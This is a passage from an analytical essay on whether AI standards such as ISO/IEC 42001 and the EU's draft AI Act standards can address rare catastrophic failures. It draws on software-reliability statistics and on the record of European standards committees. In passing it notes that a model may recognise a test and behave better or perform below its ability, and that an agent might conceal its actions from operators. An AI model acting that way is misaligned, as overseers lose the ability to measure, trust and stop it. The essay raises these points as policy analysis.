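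Redundancy looks more promising, but its benefit depends on the redundant parts failing independently, which testing may not be able to verify. In one design, three teams write the same program separately, and the system acts on the majority answer. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, two versions fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But Butler and Finelli cite an experiment with 27 versions of a program and a million test inputs, in which versions failed together much more often than independence would predict. In a more reliable system, where versions fail together once in ten million hours, a century of testing will probably find no joint failures, and the testers may wrongly conclude that the versions are independent.

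A similar problem could affect an AI developer that relies on layers of protection. Suppose the model wrongly answers 1 in 1,000 dangerous requests, a filter misses 1 in 1,000 dangerous answers, and the staff who monitor accounts miss 1 in 1,000 dangerous users. If these failures are independent, the chance that all three happen together is one in a billion. But a request in an obscure language might get past all three layers for the same reason, and then the true figure would be far higher.

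*Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion by a different method, Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with a belief about the failure rate and updates it as evidence arrives. If the observer starts with no information, the chance that a system survives another t hours after t₀ hours without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the system has a 50 per cent chance of surviving the next 1,000, but only about a 0.1 per cent chance of surviving the next million.

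An observer can do better by starting with strong beliefs, but has to justify them, which the success of the same developer's earlier products could help to do. If all ten earlier products met their target and the observer knew nothing beforehand, the chance that the eleventh will meet it is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, which is too low to support a claim about failures of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini also report that in some large systems about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running, so ordinary testing would never find most of them.

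Faster computers have since weakened part of this argument. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) noted twenty years later that engineers could now run very large numbers of simulated tests cheaply. The main doubt was now whether the simulation is realistic and whether the program that checks the results can recognise a failure. Littlewood and Strigini also objected to being credited with a fixed limit, such as 1 in 10,000. In their view, the limit depends on the system and on how much someone is willing to spend on tests.

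### Why AI is harder to test

An AI developer can run a great many trials. If each test conversation cost one cent, three million would cost $30,000 and three billion would cost $30 million, which a large company could afford. The more serious problem is that the calculation's assumptions fit AI models even less well than they fit aircraft software.

Statistical testing assumes that the tests resemble real use. Flight software receives readings from a known set of sensors, whereas users of a general-purpose model can type anything, and what they ask for changes as they find new uses. Daniels and Tudor (2022), in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, show how a small change in circumstances can undo a long failure-free record, even for simple programs. A program that mishandles 29 February could run without an error from 1 March 2016 to 28 February 2020, about 35,000 hours,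 and fail the next day. They also point out that changing the software means restarting the count of failure-free hours, unless someone can show that the change doesn't matter. A developer that updates its model every few weeks would have to keep restarting the count.

The calculation also assumes that failures occur by chance, but attackers look for them. If a safeguard fails on 1 in 1,000 attempts and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 700 attempts has about a 50 per cent chance of success. An attacker who learns from each refusal needs fewer attempts, and can publish the method so that others succeed immediately. A low failure rate among ordinary users therefore hardly limits the risk from attackers.

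A model may also recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

Finally, someone has to decide whether each trial was a failure. This is easy when a flight computer outputs the wrong rudder angle, but it may take an expert to judge whether an answer about virology would help to make a weapon. Experts cannot read three million answers. Another model can mark them, but if it misses 1 per cent of dangerous answers, it will count those failures as passes.

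### Extrapolating from smaller samples

Language models allow one shortcut that the programs of 1993 did not. A language model produces text in small pieces, and at each step it computes the probability of every possible next piece. A tester can multiply the probabilities along a particular harmful answer to calculate the chance of that exact answer, even if it is one in a billion, without waiting for it to appear.

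The tester can then look for a trend. In an invented example, she takes a random sample of users' questions and calculates the chance of a harmful answer to each. Among 100 questions the highest chance is one in a billion, among 1,000 it is one in 100 million, and among 10,000 it is one in 10 million. The highest chance rises tenfold each time the number of questions does. If that continues, she can estimate from these 10,000 questions that the worst of 100 million, the scale of real use, will have a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a harmful answer.

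The estimate is very sensitive to the trend. If the highest chance rose only fivefold at each step beyond the sample, the worst of 100 million questions would have a chance of 1 in 16,000. If it rose twentyfold, the chance would be about 1 in 60. Butler and Finelli's objection to extended curves also applies here, because only testing at the larger scale could confirm that the trend continues. The method also covers only harmful answers that the tester has thought of, and a harmful answer can have many wordings. If the model reasons at length before it answers, the tester has to sample many lines of reasoning as well. Random questions from ordinary users also don't represent the questions an attacker would ask.

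A committee could still use such a method in a standard by prescribing the sample, the calculation and a maximum for the extrapolated figure. An auditor could then repeat the work and get nearly the same number, which would satisfy the verifiability clause even though the true failure rate would remain unknown.

### Failure-rate bands and prescribed processes

Standards committees faced this problem with industrial software long before modern AI. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as those that shut down a chemical plant, has four safety integrity levels, each corresponding to a band of failure rates. Daniels and Tudor reproduce the bands for systems that run continuously, and the hours of failure-free operation that an annex to the standard gives for software with a record of use.

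| Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures per hour | Clean hours for 95% confidence | The same in years, for one copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in a million to 1 in 100,000 | 3 million | 342 |
| 2 | 1 in 10 million to 1 in a million | 30 million | 3,420 |
| 3 | 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 million | 300 million | 34,200 |
| 4 | 1 in a billion to 1 in 100 million | 3 billion | 342,000 |

The hours correspond to the strict end of each band. The lenient end requires a tenth as many, which is still 34 years for the lowest level. The figures are much smaller for a system that acts only on demand, such as an emergency shutdown. Level 4 for such a system means failing on between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 demands, and 300,000 demands without a failure are enough.

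The bands seem to conflict with the rule against untestable reliability. They don't have to for hardware, because engineers know how often valves and relays wear out and can calculate the whole system's failure rate from its parts. Software failures come from design mistakes rather than wear, and engineers have no table of how often programmers make those mistakes.

The standard deals with software by prescribing how people develop it. *The Use of Formal Methods*, a book chapter on safety engineering, explains that software requirements mostly concern the development process rather than the finished program, partly because nobody can test for such low failure rates. A company that needs level 4 follows more demanding practices than one that needs level 1. An auditor can check whether the company followed them, but it is an assumption that doing so limits failures to one in a billion hours.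 Littlewood and Strigini called it "astonishing" in 2011 that users of IEC 61508 still disagreed about what following its recommended practices shows about a system's reliability.

This approach has another drawback. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can measure software reliability in some cases but not all, so standards are unlikely to require measurement. Companies that could have measured reliability and found a way to reduce the risk may then follow the standard and never try. A committee on AI could avoid this by requiring measurement only where it is feasible. For example, it could require a measured failure rate for a model that only sorts invoices, and prescribe processes for one that answers any question.

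### Whether the processes work

Very few people have tested whether process standards make software safer. Graydon and Holloway's *Planning the Unplanned Experiment* reports on a 2014 workshop for researchers, companies and regulators on how to find out. They concluded that there was "little compelling evidence of the overall efficacy" of standards for safety-critical software. They describe relying on such a standard as an experiment, in which developers build the system and learn later whether it was safe. The experiment is unplanned because hardly anyone collects the data.

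According to Graydon and Holloway, none of the objectives in DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, directly measures how the software affects safety, or even whether the program is correct. Developers must instead show, for example, that they reviewed the requirements or that their tests exercised enough of the code.

The best evidence for process standards also comes from aviation. Daniels and Tudor report that in almost 30 years nobody had attributed the loss of an airliner in passenger service to software built to DO-178B or DO-178C failing to meet its requirements. They counted about 27,000 commercial jets in service. If each flies 3,000 hours a year, the fleet accumulates three billion hours in 37 years. Airliners are therefore approaching the amount of experience needed statistically, but they run many different programs, so their record is evidence about the process more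 than about any one program.

Graydon and Holloway give several reasons not to rely on such a record. Companies that follow the standard may build safe aircraft because they are careful, not because of the standard. Several workshop participants thought the best teams would keep building safe software without any standard. A process that suited older aircraft may also not suit newer ones with more complex or more autonomous software. Apart from these reasons, the accident record excludes mistakes in the requirements themselves. According to Daniels and Tudor, the software in the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes did what its requirements specified, but the requirements were dangerous. Nobody can write complete requirements for a general-purpose AI model, so this gap would be much larger.

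A standard may also work in ways its authors didn't intend. Graydon and Holloway suggest that it might teach developers good habits, keep incompetent firms out of the market, or give a certifier a reason to refuse approval until the developer chooses a safer design. The last of these requires a certifier with the power to refuse, which a voluntary AI standard that developers assess themselves against would lack.

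*Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (Rushby, Littlewood and Strigini, 2014) proposes a more exact account of how process evidence could help. In this theory, following a standard gives some confidence that the software contains no faults at all, and that confidence supports a cautious prediction of how long it will run without failure.

Evidence about the development process would add a lot to a record of running without failure. Suppose this evidence makes an assessor 90 per cent sure that a program has no dangerous fault, and the program then runs for 1,000 hours without failure. The chance that it survives another 1,000 hours is at least 97 per cent, however often a fault would make it fail. Without the process evidence, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives 50 per cent. A program with no fault would never fail, so the chance of surviving any period, however long,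 can't be much below 90 per cent.

The argument depends on where the 90 per cent confidence comes from, and Rushby and colleagues proposed experiments to find out. The argument suits a short program that shuts down a reactor, because such a program may well be free of faults. Large AI models make mistakes every day, so no assessor could start with 90 per cent confidence that one is free of faults. An assessor could at most claim that a model lacks one particular fault, such as the knowledge needed to design a pathogen.

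### What an auditor can check

Defenders of consensus standards can accept these statistics and reply that a useful requirement doesn't have to state a failure rate. A committee can require measures that make a catastrophe less likely, as long as an auditor can confirm they are in place. AI management-system standards and the rules for building pressure vessels already take this form.

One such requirement is to provide a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use in a particular setting. According to Graydon and Holloway, ISO 26262, the consensus standard for safety in car electronics, already requires a safety case with specified evidence. The drafting rules therefore haven't stopped ISO from requiring one.

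The verifiability rule affects how a committee can ask for a safety case. "The developer shall produce a convincing safety case" is not verifiable, because "convincing" is as undefined as "sufficiently strong". The committee could instead list what the argument has to cover, what evidence each part needs and who has to review it. An auditor can check every item, but a developer can also satisfy every item with a poor argument. The quality of the argument then depends on the reviewers, and a committee can specify their qualifications and independence more easily than their judgement.

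The evidence in a safety case also depends on whether the developer has identified the right dangers. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, found that frontier developers' safety frameworks mentioned workshops and discussions with experts but described no systematic method for identifying hazards. He recommends a method from aviation and other high-hazard industries, in which analysts map who or what controls each part of a system and ask how each control action could cause harm if it came too late, lasted too long or never came. In a pilot at Google, two engineers working part-time for five months found defects in a system, and catching these at the design stage would probably have prevented at least four major incidents. The pilot concerned the reliability of an online service, where incidents are common enough to count, so it is only indirect evidence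 about catastrophes. But a standard could require the method, and an auditor could check whether the developer had used it.

Capability thresholds avoid the statistical problem more directly. Mylius reports that all the frontier AI companies have published frameworks that tie safeguards to what a model can do. A standard might require a developer to restrict access to a model and store it under stricter security if it completes more than 20 per cent of a set of laboratory-planning tasks. A few hundred trials are enough to test this because the ability to do a task is not a rare event, whereas measuring the rate of catastrophe would take millions or billions of trials. If a model succeeds on 40 per cent of 300 tasks, its true success rate is probably between 34 and 46 per cent, which is well above the threshold.

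The committee would still have to choose the threshold, and no test can show that 20 per cent is right. A model might also score low because the testers used it badly, or because it detected the test and performed below its ability. The safeguards need checking too. If the standard required them to stop at least 999 in 1,000 attempts at misuse, stopping about 3,000 test attempts without a failure would verify this, but only for the kinds of attack that the testers tried.

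In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini suggested another approach: designing the surrounding system so that the software doesn't need to be extremely reliable. British guidelines for nuclear plants did this by telling assessors never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands, however good it looked. A plant that needed a lower risk had to have a separate safety mechanism as well. For an agent that works on a power grid, an AI standard could similarly require a separate device, outside the agent's control, that stops any command that would disconnect more than a set number of homes. An inspector could test that device in an afternoon. No similar device can take back a pathogen recipe once a model has given it to a user, so for that danger the committee would have to rely on thresholds, safeguards and reviewers' judgement.

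## What AI standards say about catastrophic failure

The drafting rules allow a committee to require capability thresholds, attacks on the system by outside experts, or a systematic search for hazards. ISO/IEC 42001, the most widely adopted international AI standard, requires none of these by name. It requires a company to run a process for finding and reducing risks, but the company decides how much risk is acceptable.

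### ISO/IEC 42001 and its annexes

ISO/IEC 42001 applies to organisations of any size that provide or use products containing AI. India adopted it word for word as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Information Technology — Artificial Intelligence — Management System* (2024).

The requirements are mainly in clauses 4 to 10. An organisation must set criteria that separate acceptable from unacceptable risks, assess its AI risks against them, choose measures ("controls" in ISO/IEC's terms) to reduce those risks, and audit the whole system at planned intervals.

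Annex A lists 38 controls, such as keeping event logs and giving staff a way to report concerns. The organisation must compare its controls with this list, but it can omit any listed control if it writes down a justification, for example that its risk assessment found the control unnecessary. Annex B gives advice on each control, in "should" sentences. The organisation must consider this advice but doesn't have to justify ignoring it. Annex C, which is informative, lists possible objectives and sources of risk.

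The requirements, the 38 controls and the listed risk sources don't mention mass deaths, weapons or loss of control over an AI system. Annex B comes closest, with advice on harm to society that covers election interference, misinformation, biased criminal justice and unfair access to loans. It also notes that malfunctions can kill or injure people, with self-driving cars as an example.

ISO/IEC name one global danger in a binding clause: the organisation "shall determine whether climate change is a relevant issue". The same sentence appears in ISO's other management-system standards. A committee could therefore write a similar sentence about mass-casualty misuse, and an auditor could easily check compliance. That requirement alone would achieve little, because a company could meet it by considering such misuse and deciding that it is not a relevant issue.

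### A model that might help make a weapon

Suppose a developer has a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, and wants a certificate of conformity with ISO/IEC 42001.

| Stage | What the developer must do | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Document what the management system covers | Where the boundary lies |
| Risk criteria | Set criteria for acceptable risk | How much risk is acceptable |
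| Impact assessment | Determine and document what foreseeable misuse could do to people and societies | How to investigate, and whether outsiders see the result |
| Risk assessment | Assess the consequences and, where applicable, the realistic likelihood | The method, and whether to use numbers |
| Treatment | Select the necessary controls and justify omissions from Annex A | Which controls to use and how strong they are |
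| Remaining risk | Get approval from designated managers | Who those managers are, and whether they accept the risk |
| After release | Monitor, audit and correct failures to meet requirements | What to monitor, and how often |

The impact assessment is the most useful stage here, because it has to cover foreseeable misuse as well as intended use. The developer could hardly call biological weapons unforeseeable when the largest AI companies name them in their safety policies. It would have to record the danger, take it into account in the risk assessment and have a manager accept any remaining risk. A court or regulator could later ask for those records.

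The risk criteria are much weaker. If an outbreak would kill a million people, a developer that accepts a yearly probability of 1 in 10,000 accepts 100 expected deaths a year. A competitor that accepts only 1 in 10 million accepts one expected death every ten years, yet both can conform. A company that rates its risks "low", "medium" or "high" can also conform, provided that its method can give consistent and comparable results when repeated.

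Suppose outside biologists test the model before release and get dangerous help from it. If the developer had made release conditional on the testers getting no such help, it has broken its own requirement, and under ISO/IEC 42001 it must correct the problem, look for the cause and check for similar problems. If it had set no such condition, it must still review any safeguard that proved ineffective. But the standard doesn't require it to delay the release or tell a government. An employee who objects may have a confidential way to report the problem inside the company, but the standard lets the company leave out that control if it justifies doing so.

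### Risk to the organisation and risk to everyone else

Two older ISO documents define risk differently, and the difference matters most when the victims are outsiders. ISO 31000, the general risk management standard, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, whether good or bad. ISO/IEC Guide 51, which advises committees on how to write about safety, defines it as the combination of the probability and severity of harm.

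Suppose a company is worth $10 billion, and its model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing an outbreak that costs the world $1 trillion. The company can't lose more than it has, so its expected loss is at most $1 million a year, while the expected harm to the world is $100 million. A safeguard that costs $5 million a year and halves the probability would save the company at most $500,000 a year and the world $50 million. If the company's only objective is to protect its finances, the safeguard would fare badly in an ISO 31000 assessment, even though an assessment of harm under Guide 51 would strongly support it.

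ISO 31000 lets a company make public safety one of its objectives. But it also accepts ways of treating risk that leave the harm unchanged, such as transferring the risk or simply accepting it (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*). A developer that insures itself against lawsuits reduces the risk to its own objectives without making the people its AI could harm any safer.

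ISO/IEC 42001 falls between the two. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty" and requires the organisation to identify risks that help or hinder its AI objectives, but also to assess the consequences for individuals and societies. A note allows the organisation to adopt Guide 51's definition instead. Two certified developers that both report a low risk could therefore be measuring different things.

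Guide 51 also defines tolerable risk by the values of society rather than the company's appetite for risk. It doesn't give a number, and it has no force over a company until a committee builds it into a standard, as the medical devices committee did in ISO 14971. Some of the best-known numerical limits come from regulators. Ziosi and colleagues cite the British nuclear regulator, which treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year as unacceptable and one below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

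### Guidance on AI risk

ISO/IEC 23894 applies ISO 31000 to AI. ISO/IEC (2023) describes it as guidance that any organisation can customise, so it contains no requirements for an auditor to check. It makes top management ultimately responsible and lets the organisation choose its own risk criteria.

Some of the advice would help with rare catastrophes, including the advice to consider combinations and sequences of risks, use several methods of analysis and allow for controls failing. A developer that followed it might discover that its layers of protection can all fail together. But the listed sources of risk are general features of AI systems, such as complex surroundings, faulty hardware and lack of transparency.

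Europe has adopted both documents. According to BSI's *BS EN ISO/IEC 23894:2024* (2024), CEN and CENELEC's joint AI committee took over the text of ISO/IEC 23894. *Information technology* (2026), from the Slovenian standards body SIST, is a national edition of the European version of ISO/IEC 42001. Adoption alone doesn't create a presumption of conformity with the AI Act.

### Functional safety and fail-safe design

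Functional safety is the part of safety that depends on a control system working correctly, such as the system that shuts down an overheating reactor. ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) describes risk factors and methods for AI in such systems. It covers both AI that performs a safety function and conventional devices that guard AI-controlled equipment. As a Technical Report, it contains no requirements. SC 42 has since been working on a Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440.

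ISO's policy brief *Harnessing international standards for responsible AI development and governance* describes another Technical Specification, ISO/IEC TS 8200, as a framework of principles and approaches for keeping automated AI systems controllable, reliable and aligned with human values. Of the ISO/IEC documents discussed here, TS 8200 comes closest to addressing loss of control. Its usefulness against a catastrophe would depend on whether operators notice the problem in time. An operator can stop a robot they see misbehaving, but a stop command may come too late for an agent that conceals what it is doing.

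IEEE 7009, also from 2024, covers the fail-safe design of autonomous and semi-autonomous systems. Its scope includes procedures to measure, test and certify a system's ability to fail safely, on a scale from weak to strong. These procedures are closer to an outcome requirement than anything in ISO/IEC 42001, because a tester can cut a robot's sensors and see whether it stops. The scope doesn't single out mass-casualty harm, and the approach works only for a system that can reach a safe state, such as a drone that can land.

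### The European drafts

The European texts start from a definition of risk much closer to Guide 51's. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and for high-risk systems the relevant harms are those to health, safety and fundamental rights. The draft European standards on risk management (prEN 18228) and quality management (prEN 18286) have to support the Act's aim of preventing those harms, so a provider can't meet the law merely by protecting its own business.

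The provider still judges first whether the remaining risk is acceptable, but public authorities can challenge that judgement. The quality management system must also include a procedure for reporting serious incidents, which under the Act include deaths and the serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. These would include an AI system shutting down a national grid for weeks, but the duty to report begins only after the failure.

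The larger gap is that these standards cover only high-risk systems. They apply to an AI system used as a safety component in an electricity network, but usually not to a general-purpose chatbot that helps someone make a pathogen.

### Company frameworks compared with standards

Frontier AI companies have written their own safety frameworks, which tie safeguards to what a model can do. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta with ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894, Guide 51 and ISO 14971. It covers the usual stages of risk management, from assigning responsibility to reducing the risk.

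The frameworks contain much that the standards lack. They name biological weapons and cyberattacks, whereas the standards describe only how to look for risks. Some use simple early tests to decide when a model needs more intensive ones, which Guide 51 doesn't cover. Several provide for outside testing, which is rare in the standards, and some provide for reporting serious incidents, which ISO 31000, ISO/IEC 23894 and Guide 51 don't explicitly address. Meta ties its thresholds directly to decisions to stop development, withhold a model or release it.

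The standards cover the reasoning behind risk judgements better than the companies' frameworks do. Under ISO/IEC 23894, organisations should decide how they will measure consequences and likelihood, but the companies rarely explain why they set a threshold where they did or how a test result translates into a probability of harm. It is also unclear whether a "high" level for cyberattacks represents the same risk as a "high" level for biology. Under ISO 31000, organisations should consider the limits of their knowledge, but the frameworks include little about this even though the risks they cover are highly uncertain.

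OpenAI includes a risk in its framework only if the risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. The measurability criterion is a particular problem for rare failures. A private framework can therefore have the same difficulty with unmeasurable dangers as a consensus standard that has to be verifiable.

Ziosi and colleagues recommend that future standards combine the companies' specific measures with the more systematic method of existing standards. Their comparison relies on what companies publish, so a justification missing from a framework may exist in an internal file. It covers only five companies and mostly leaves out ISO/IEC 42001. Several contributors also work for organisations involved in AI standards, which may incline them to think standards are worth improving. The most important limit is that comparing texts can't show whether either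 kind of document prevents harm.

### What science has yet to settle

Slow progress on a standard may not be the committee's fault if experts don't yet know how to measure or reduce the risk. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi and colleagues reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management and sorted the unsolved problems by cause: a lack of scientific consensus, a poor fit with established risk management, or a failure to apply what people already agree on.

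They list 26 problems in risk planning, identification and analysis. They attribute only about a quarter of these to a lack of scientific consensus and more than two-fifths to a poor fit with established methods. A standards committee is well placed to address the poor fit, for example by deciding how to set the boundaries of a risk assessment when thousands of companies build products on one model.

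The problems that matter most for rare catastrophes are harder. There is little past data, and almost none on loss of control, so asking experts for probabilities may be the only option. Researchers have barely studied how well that works for frontier AI. AI incident databases don't make up for the missing data, because they depend on voluntary reports and may over-represent events that attract publicity. Many safeguards are also too new to have a track record.

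Ziosi and colleagues also warn about marginal risk, the extra risk a model adds to a baseline. Companies choose different baselines, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. If each release may be 5 per cent riskier than the last, the total risk could double after 15 releases, even though every release passed. A standard could prevent this by requiring all companies to use the same fixed baseline.

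These counts are only a rough guide. The list isn't meant to be exhaustive, and Ziosi and colleagues caution that an area may have few listed problems because researchers understand it too poorly to describe them. They don't propose solutions.

### Attempts to name catastrophic risk

In 2022, Anthony Barrett and three colleagues tried to bring catastrophic failure into AI standards. Their paper, *Actionable Guidance for High-Consequence AI Risk Management*, proposed wording for the AI Risk Management Framework then being drafted by NIST, the US government's measurement and standards agency. They recommended that developers look for unintended uses, assess factors that could lead to catastrophe, and report what they found. They also proposed a supplement for general-purpose models.

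NIST's framework, published in January 2023, advises organisations to safely stop development and deployment where catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage those risks. NIST's 2024 supplement on generative AI lists help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons among the technology's risks. Many people commented on the drafts, so it is hard to tell how much of this came from Barrett and his colleagues. They later developed their own supplement for general-purpose models at the University of California, Berkeley.

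The ideas therefore entered voluntary government guidance, which NIST could issue without a vote of national bodies. They made less progress in ISO and IEC. ISO/IEC 42001, published later in 2023, cites NIST's framework on the roles organisations can play, but has no equivalent of the advice to stop.

China has also named catastrophic dangers in a document that recommends measures but isn't a formal standard. The AI Safety Governance Framework, which the national cybersecurity standards committee released in 2024 and revised in 2025, covers the misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and the possibility that AI escapes human control.

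GB/T 45654, a Chinese national standard for generative AI services that took effect in November 2025, contains firmer requirements, mostly about illegal, discriminatory or otherwise harmful content. A provider must test a sample of its model's answers, and at least 90 per cent must be acceptable. This rule can catch a model that often produces banned content, but not a failure that happens once in a million conversations. The standard may still become the basis for stricter rules, since according to ISO, China often tests a policy as a voluntary standard before making it mandatory. Because the government plays a strong role in this process, China is a poor test of what independent interests can produce by consensus.

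### Filling in the general text later

Standard-setters can reply that critics are looking for catastrophic risk in the wrong kind of document. ISO's policy brief, which states that it isn't ISO's official position, argues that international standards have the most impact when they lay foundations, because consensus takes time and AI changes quickly. On this view, a general standard should establish who is responsible for risk and how a company must manage it, and later documents should add the details for particular uses. ISO/IEC 42001 describes integration with other general or sector-specific standards as essential.

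For medical devices, ISO 14971 requires manufacturers to manage risk in terms of the probability and severity of harm, which is more specific than anything in ISO 31000. A frontier AI standard could follow this example by building on ISO/IEC 42001. It could require a developer's risk criteria to include biological weapons, set a capability threshold and specify which outside experts must test the model. A developer that follows ISO/IEC 42001 would already have the audits, records and responsible managers that such rules need.

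ISO/IEC 42001 leaves these details mainly to sectors such as health, transport and energy, but a general-purpose model belongs to no single sector. A hospital that uses the model can follow medical standards without examining whether the same model could help a terrorist. A standard for the model itself is still missing, and work that might lead to one has only recently begun, with an American project on frontier AI and a preliminary ISO/IEC item on AI safety. Until these efforts produce requirements, a developer can hold a valid ISO/IEC 42001 certificate with whatever limit on catastrophic risk its managers have chosen.

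## AI standards committees observed at work

JTC 21, the joint AI committee of CEN and CENELEC, has spent more than three years writing standards for the EU's AI Act. Its work has left the fullest public record of how a large consensus committee handles AI, although the committee hasn't yet had to deal with frontier models.

### Europe's missed deadlines

The European Commission asked in May 2023 for the standards to be ready by April 2025, which gave the committee 23 months. European standards take six years on average, according to The Brussels Times' *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures* (2026), so the Commission was asking a young committee to work about three times as fast as usual.

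The European Commission was also asking for standards to support an unfinished law. The EU published the AI Act in July 2024, 14 months into the 23 months allowed for writing the standards. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed every draft. The Commission later reported that they had found problems with the standards' level of technical detail, structure and scope, and with how they fitted together. The deadline passed two months after the review.

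The Commission amended its request in June 2025, but two sources give different dates for the new deadline. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives August 2025. The Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), a presentation by the committee's secretariat to national governments, gives August 2026. By August 2026, CEN and CENELEC had adopted only one of the main standards, on quality management.

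In October 2025, the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC asked JTC 21 to set up a small group of experts, already active in the work, to finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*. The working groups, which normally write the drafts, would receive them for information and final comments. The boards also shortened the approval stage. If a draft passes the enquiry, the national members skip the formal vote, and the committee keeps any comments from the enquiry for the next version of the standard.

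The quality management draft then went to enquiry on 30 October 2025, according to iTeh Standards' *prEN 18286*, an online catalogue entry, and formal approval closed the following June. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), went to enquiry in May 2026. The cybersecurity draft went to enquiry the same month, about eight months after its due date. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18282* gives January 2027 as the cybersecurity standard's publication date, so the committee will probably miss the boards' target of making the standards available by the end of 2026.

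In October 2026 the European Parliament still listed only one of the requested standards, the one on quality management, as published. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, even a published standard creates no presumption of conformity until the Commission has reviewed and cited it.

Meanwhile, the EU delayed the AI Act's high-risk rules. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) reported that in November 2025 the Commission proposed tying the start of these rules to the availability of standards and other support. The Parliament and the Council amended the Act in May 2026. The rules will now apply from December 2027 instead of August 2026 for uses such as hiring, and from August 2028 instead of August 2027 for AI built into products that the EU already regulates.

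Companies that would rather not comply thus gained 12 to 16 months, whether or not they had done anything to slow the committee. The war-of-attrition models leave out this incentive.

### Objections to the shortcut

Many of the experts disliked the boards' decision. In *Navigating the AI Act standards maze*, Adam Leon Smith describes heated debates among the experts over working methods, participation rules and governance. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the fast track could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

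Peter Brown, writing for the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, went further and accused CEN and CENELEC of abandoning consensus in favour of a smaller and less accountable group. He reported that SC 42, the ISO/IEC subcommittee on AI, had responded by pausing "parallel development", the arrangement under which the European and international committees work on the same text. Brown thinks the EU should use global standards where they exist, so he already had reason to dislike the European project.

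The charge is too strong, because every draft still goes to an enquiry in which all the national members vote, and a large enough minority can still defeat it. The boards did remove most of the work of reconciling objections. In the normal procedure, a country that finds a flaw during the enquiry can expect the committee to deal with it before the final text. Under the shortcut, that country must either vote against the whole draft or wait for the next version.

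This change could help or hurt requirements against rare catastrophes. Companies have fewer rounds of comments in which to weaken a strict requirement. But a safety researcher who notices at the enquiry that a draft ignores some danger may have to wait years for a correction. In the meantime, the standard could give companies a presumption of conformity.

The episode also shows that consensus bodies can speed up when a powerful institution presses them to. The Commission had money and a law behind it, and it could write its own "common specifications" if the standards failed. No comparable institution is pressing ISO and IEC for a standard on frontier AI.

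### Why the standards were late

The clearest case of disagreement causing delay concerns ISO/IEC 42001, the international management-system standard. *Bias baked in* (2025), an investigation by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, reports that American interests and large technology companies wanted to use it as the quality management standard for the AI Act. Other experts objected that it was about organisations, whereas the Act was about products. The two sides eventually agreed to go through the standard line by line and depart from it where necessary. According to Corporate Europe Observatory, the dispute delayed the start of the work by more than a year.

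The 12-month dispute doesn't explain the whole delay. CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard in July 2026, 38 months after the request. Without the dispute it might have taken 26 months, which would still have missed the first deadline by about three months. It was also the first standard to be completed, even though its dispute is the best documented. The others may have had unreported disputes, but they may also have been harder to write because the drafters had less existing text to work from.

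Staffing was another problem. The secretariat told governments that many of the experts were new to drafting standards. An officer on one national AI committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people followed the work and at most five wrote the standards. In July 2026 JTC 21 had 35 documents under development, according to Portail Qualité's *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's standards body, though not all of them support the Act.

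The small drafting group looks like a remedy for this shortage as much as for disagreement. If deep conflict had been the main cause of the delays, drafts written by a few people would probably have failed at the enquiry. The quality management draft passed, but it went to enquiry only two weeks after the boards' decision, so the small group could have contributed little to it. The results for the six delayed drafts will be more informative.

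The Commission caused some of the delay. It requested standards before the law was final, then issued the amended request two months after the original deadline. Its reviewers also use a checklist that many drafters of management-system standards would find unfamiliar. A harmonised standard should contain reproducible tests, and its requirements should concern the product's design and properties, not the company's competence or resources.

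That last criterion could hinder rules on rare failures. If nobody can measure the rate of catastrophe, a committee may want to require developers to employ security staff with certain skills or spend a minimum amount on outside testing, and both are requirements on the company's competence or resources. The Commission did accept the need for a quality management standard, because the Act itself requires a quality management system. A future law on frontier AI could similarly make room for requirements on staff and spending.

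The subject was also new. Smith points out that the Commission wanted standards in areas with no state of the art to write down. But novelty can't explain why European standards are slow in general. He mentions that the revision of the standard for cement, which has changed much less than AI, has been under way for more than a decade.

This evidence supports a modest version of the sceptics' complaint. Disagreement delayed one standard by about a year and the rest by an unknown amount. JTC 21 missed a deadline that hardly any European committee would have met. It produced its first requested standard in roughly half the average time, though that is still slow relative to AI development.

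### Who sits on the committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of JTC 21's members. Corporate Europe Observatory tried to compile one by searching LinkedIn for people who mentioned the committee, and added others from colleagues' posts and conference profiles. It identified 143 people.

| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
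| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
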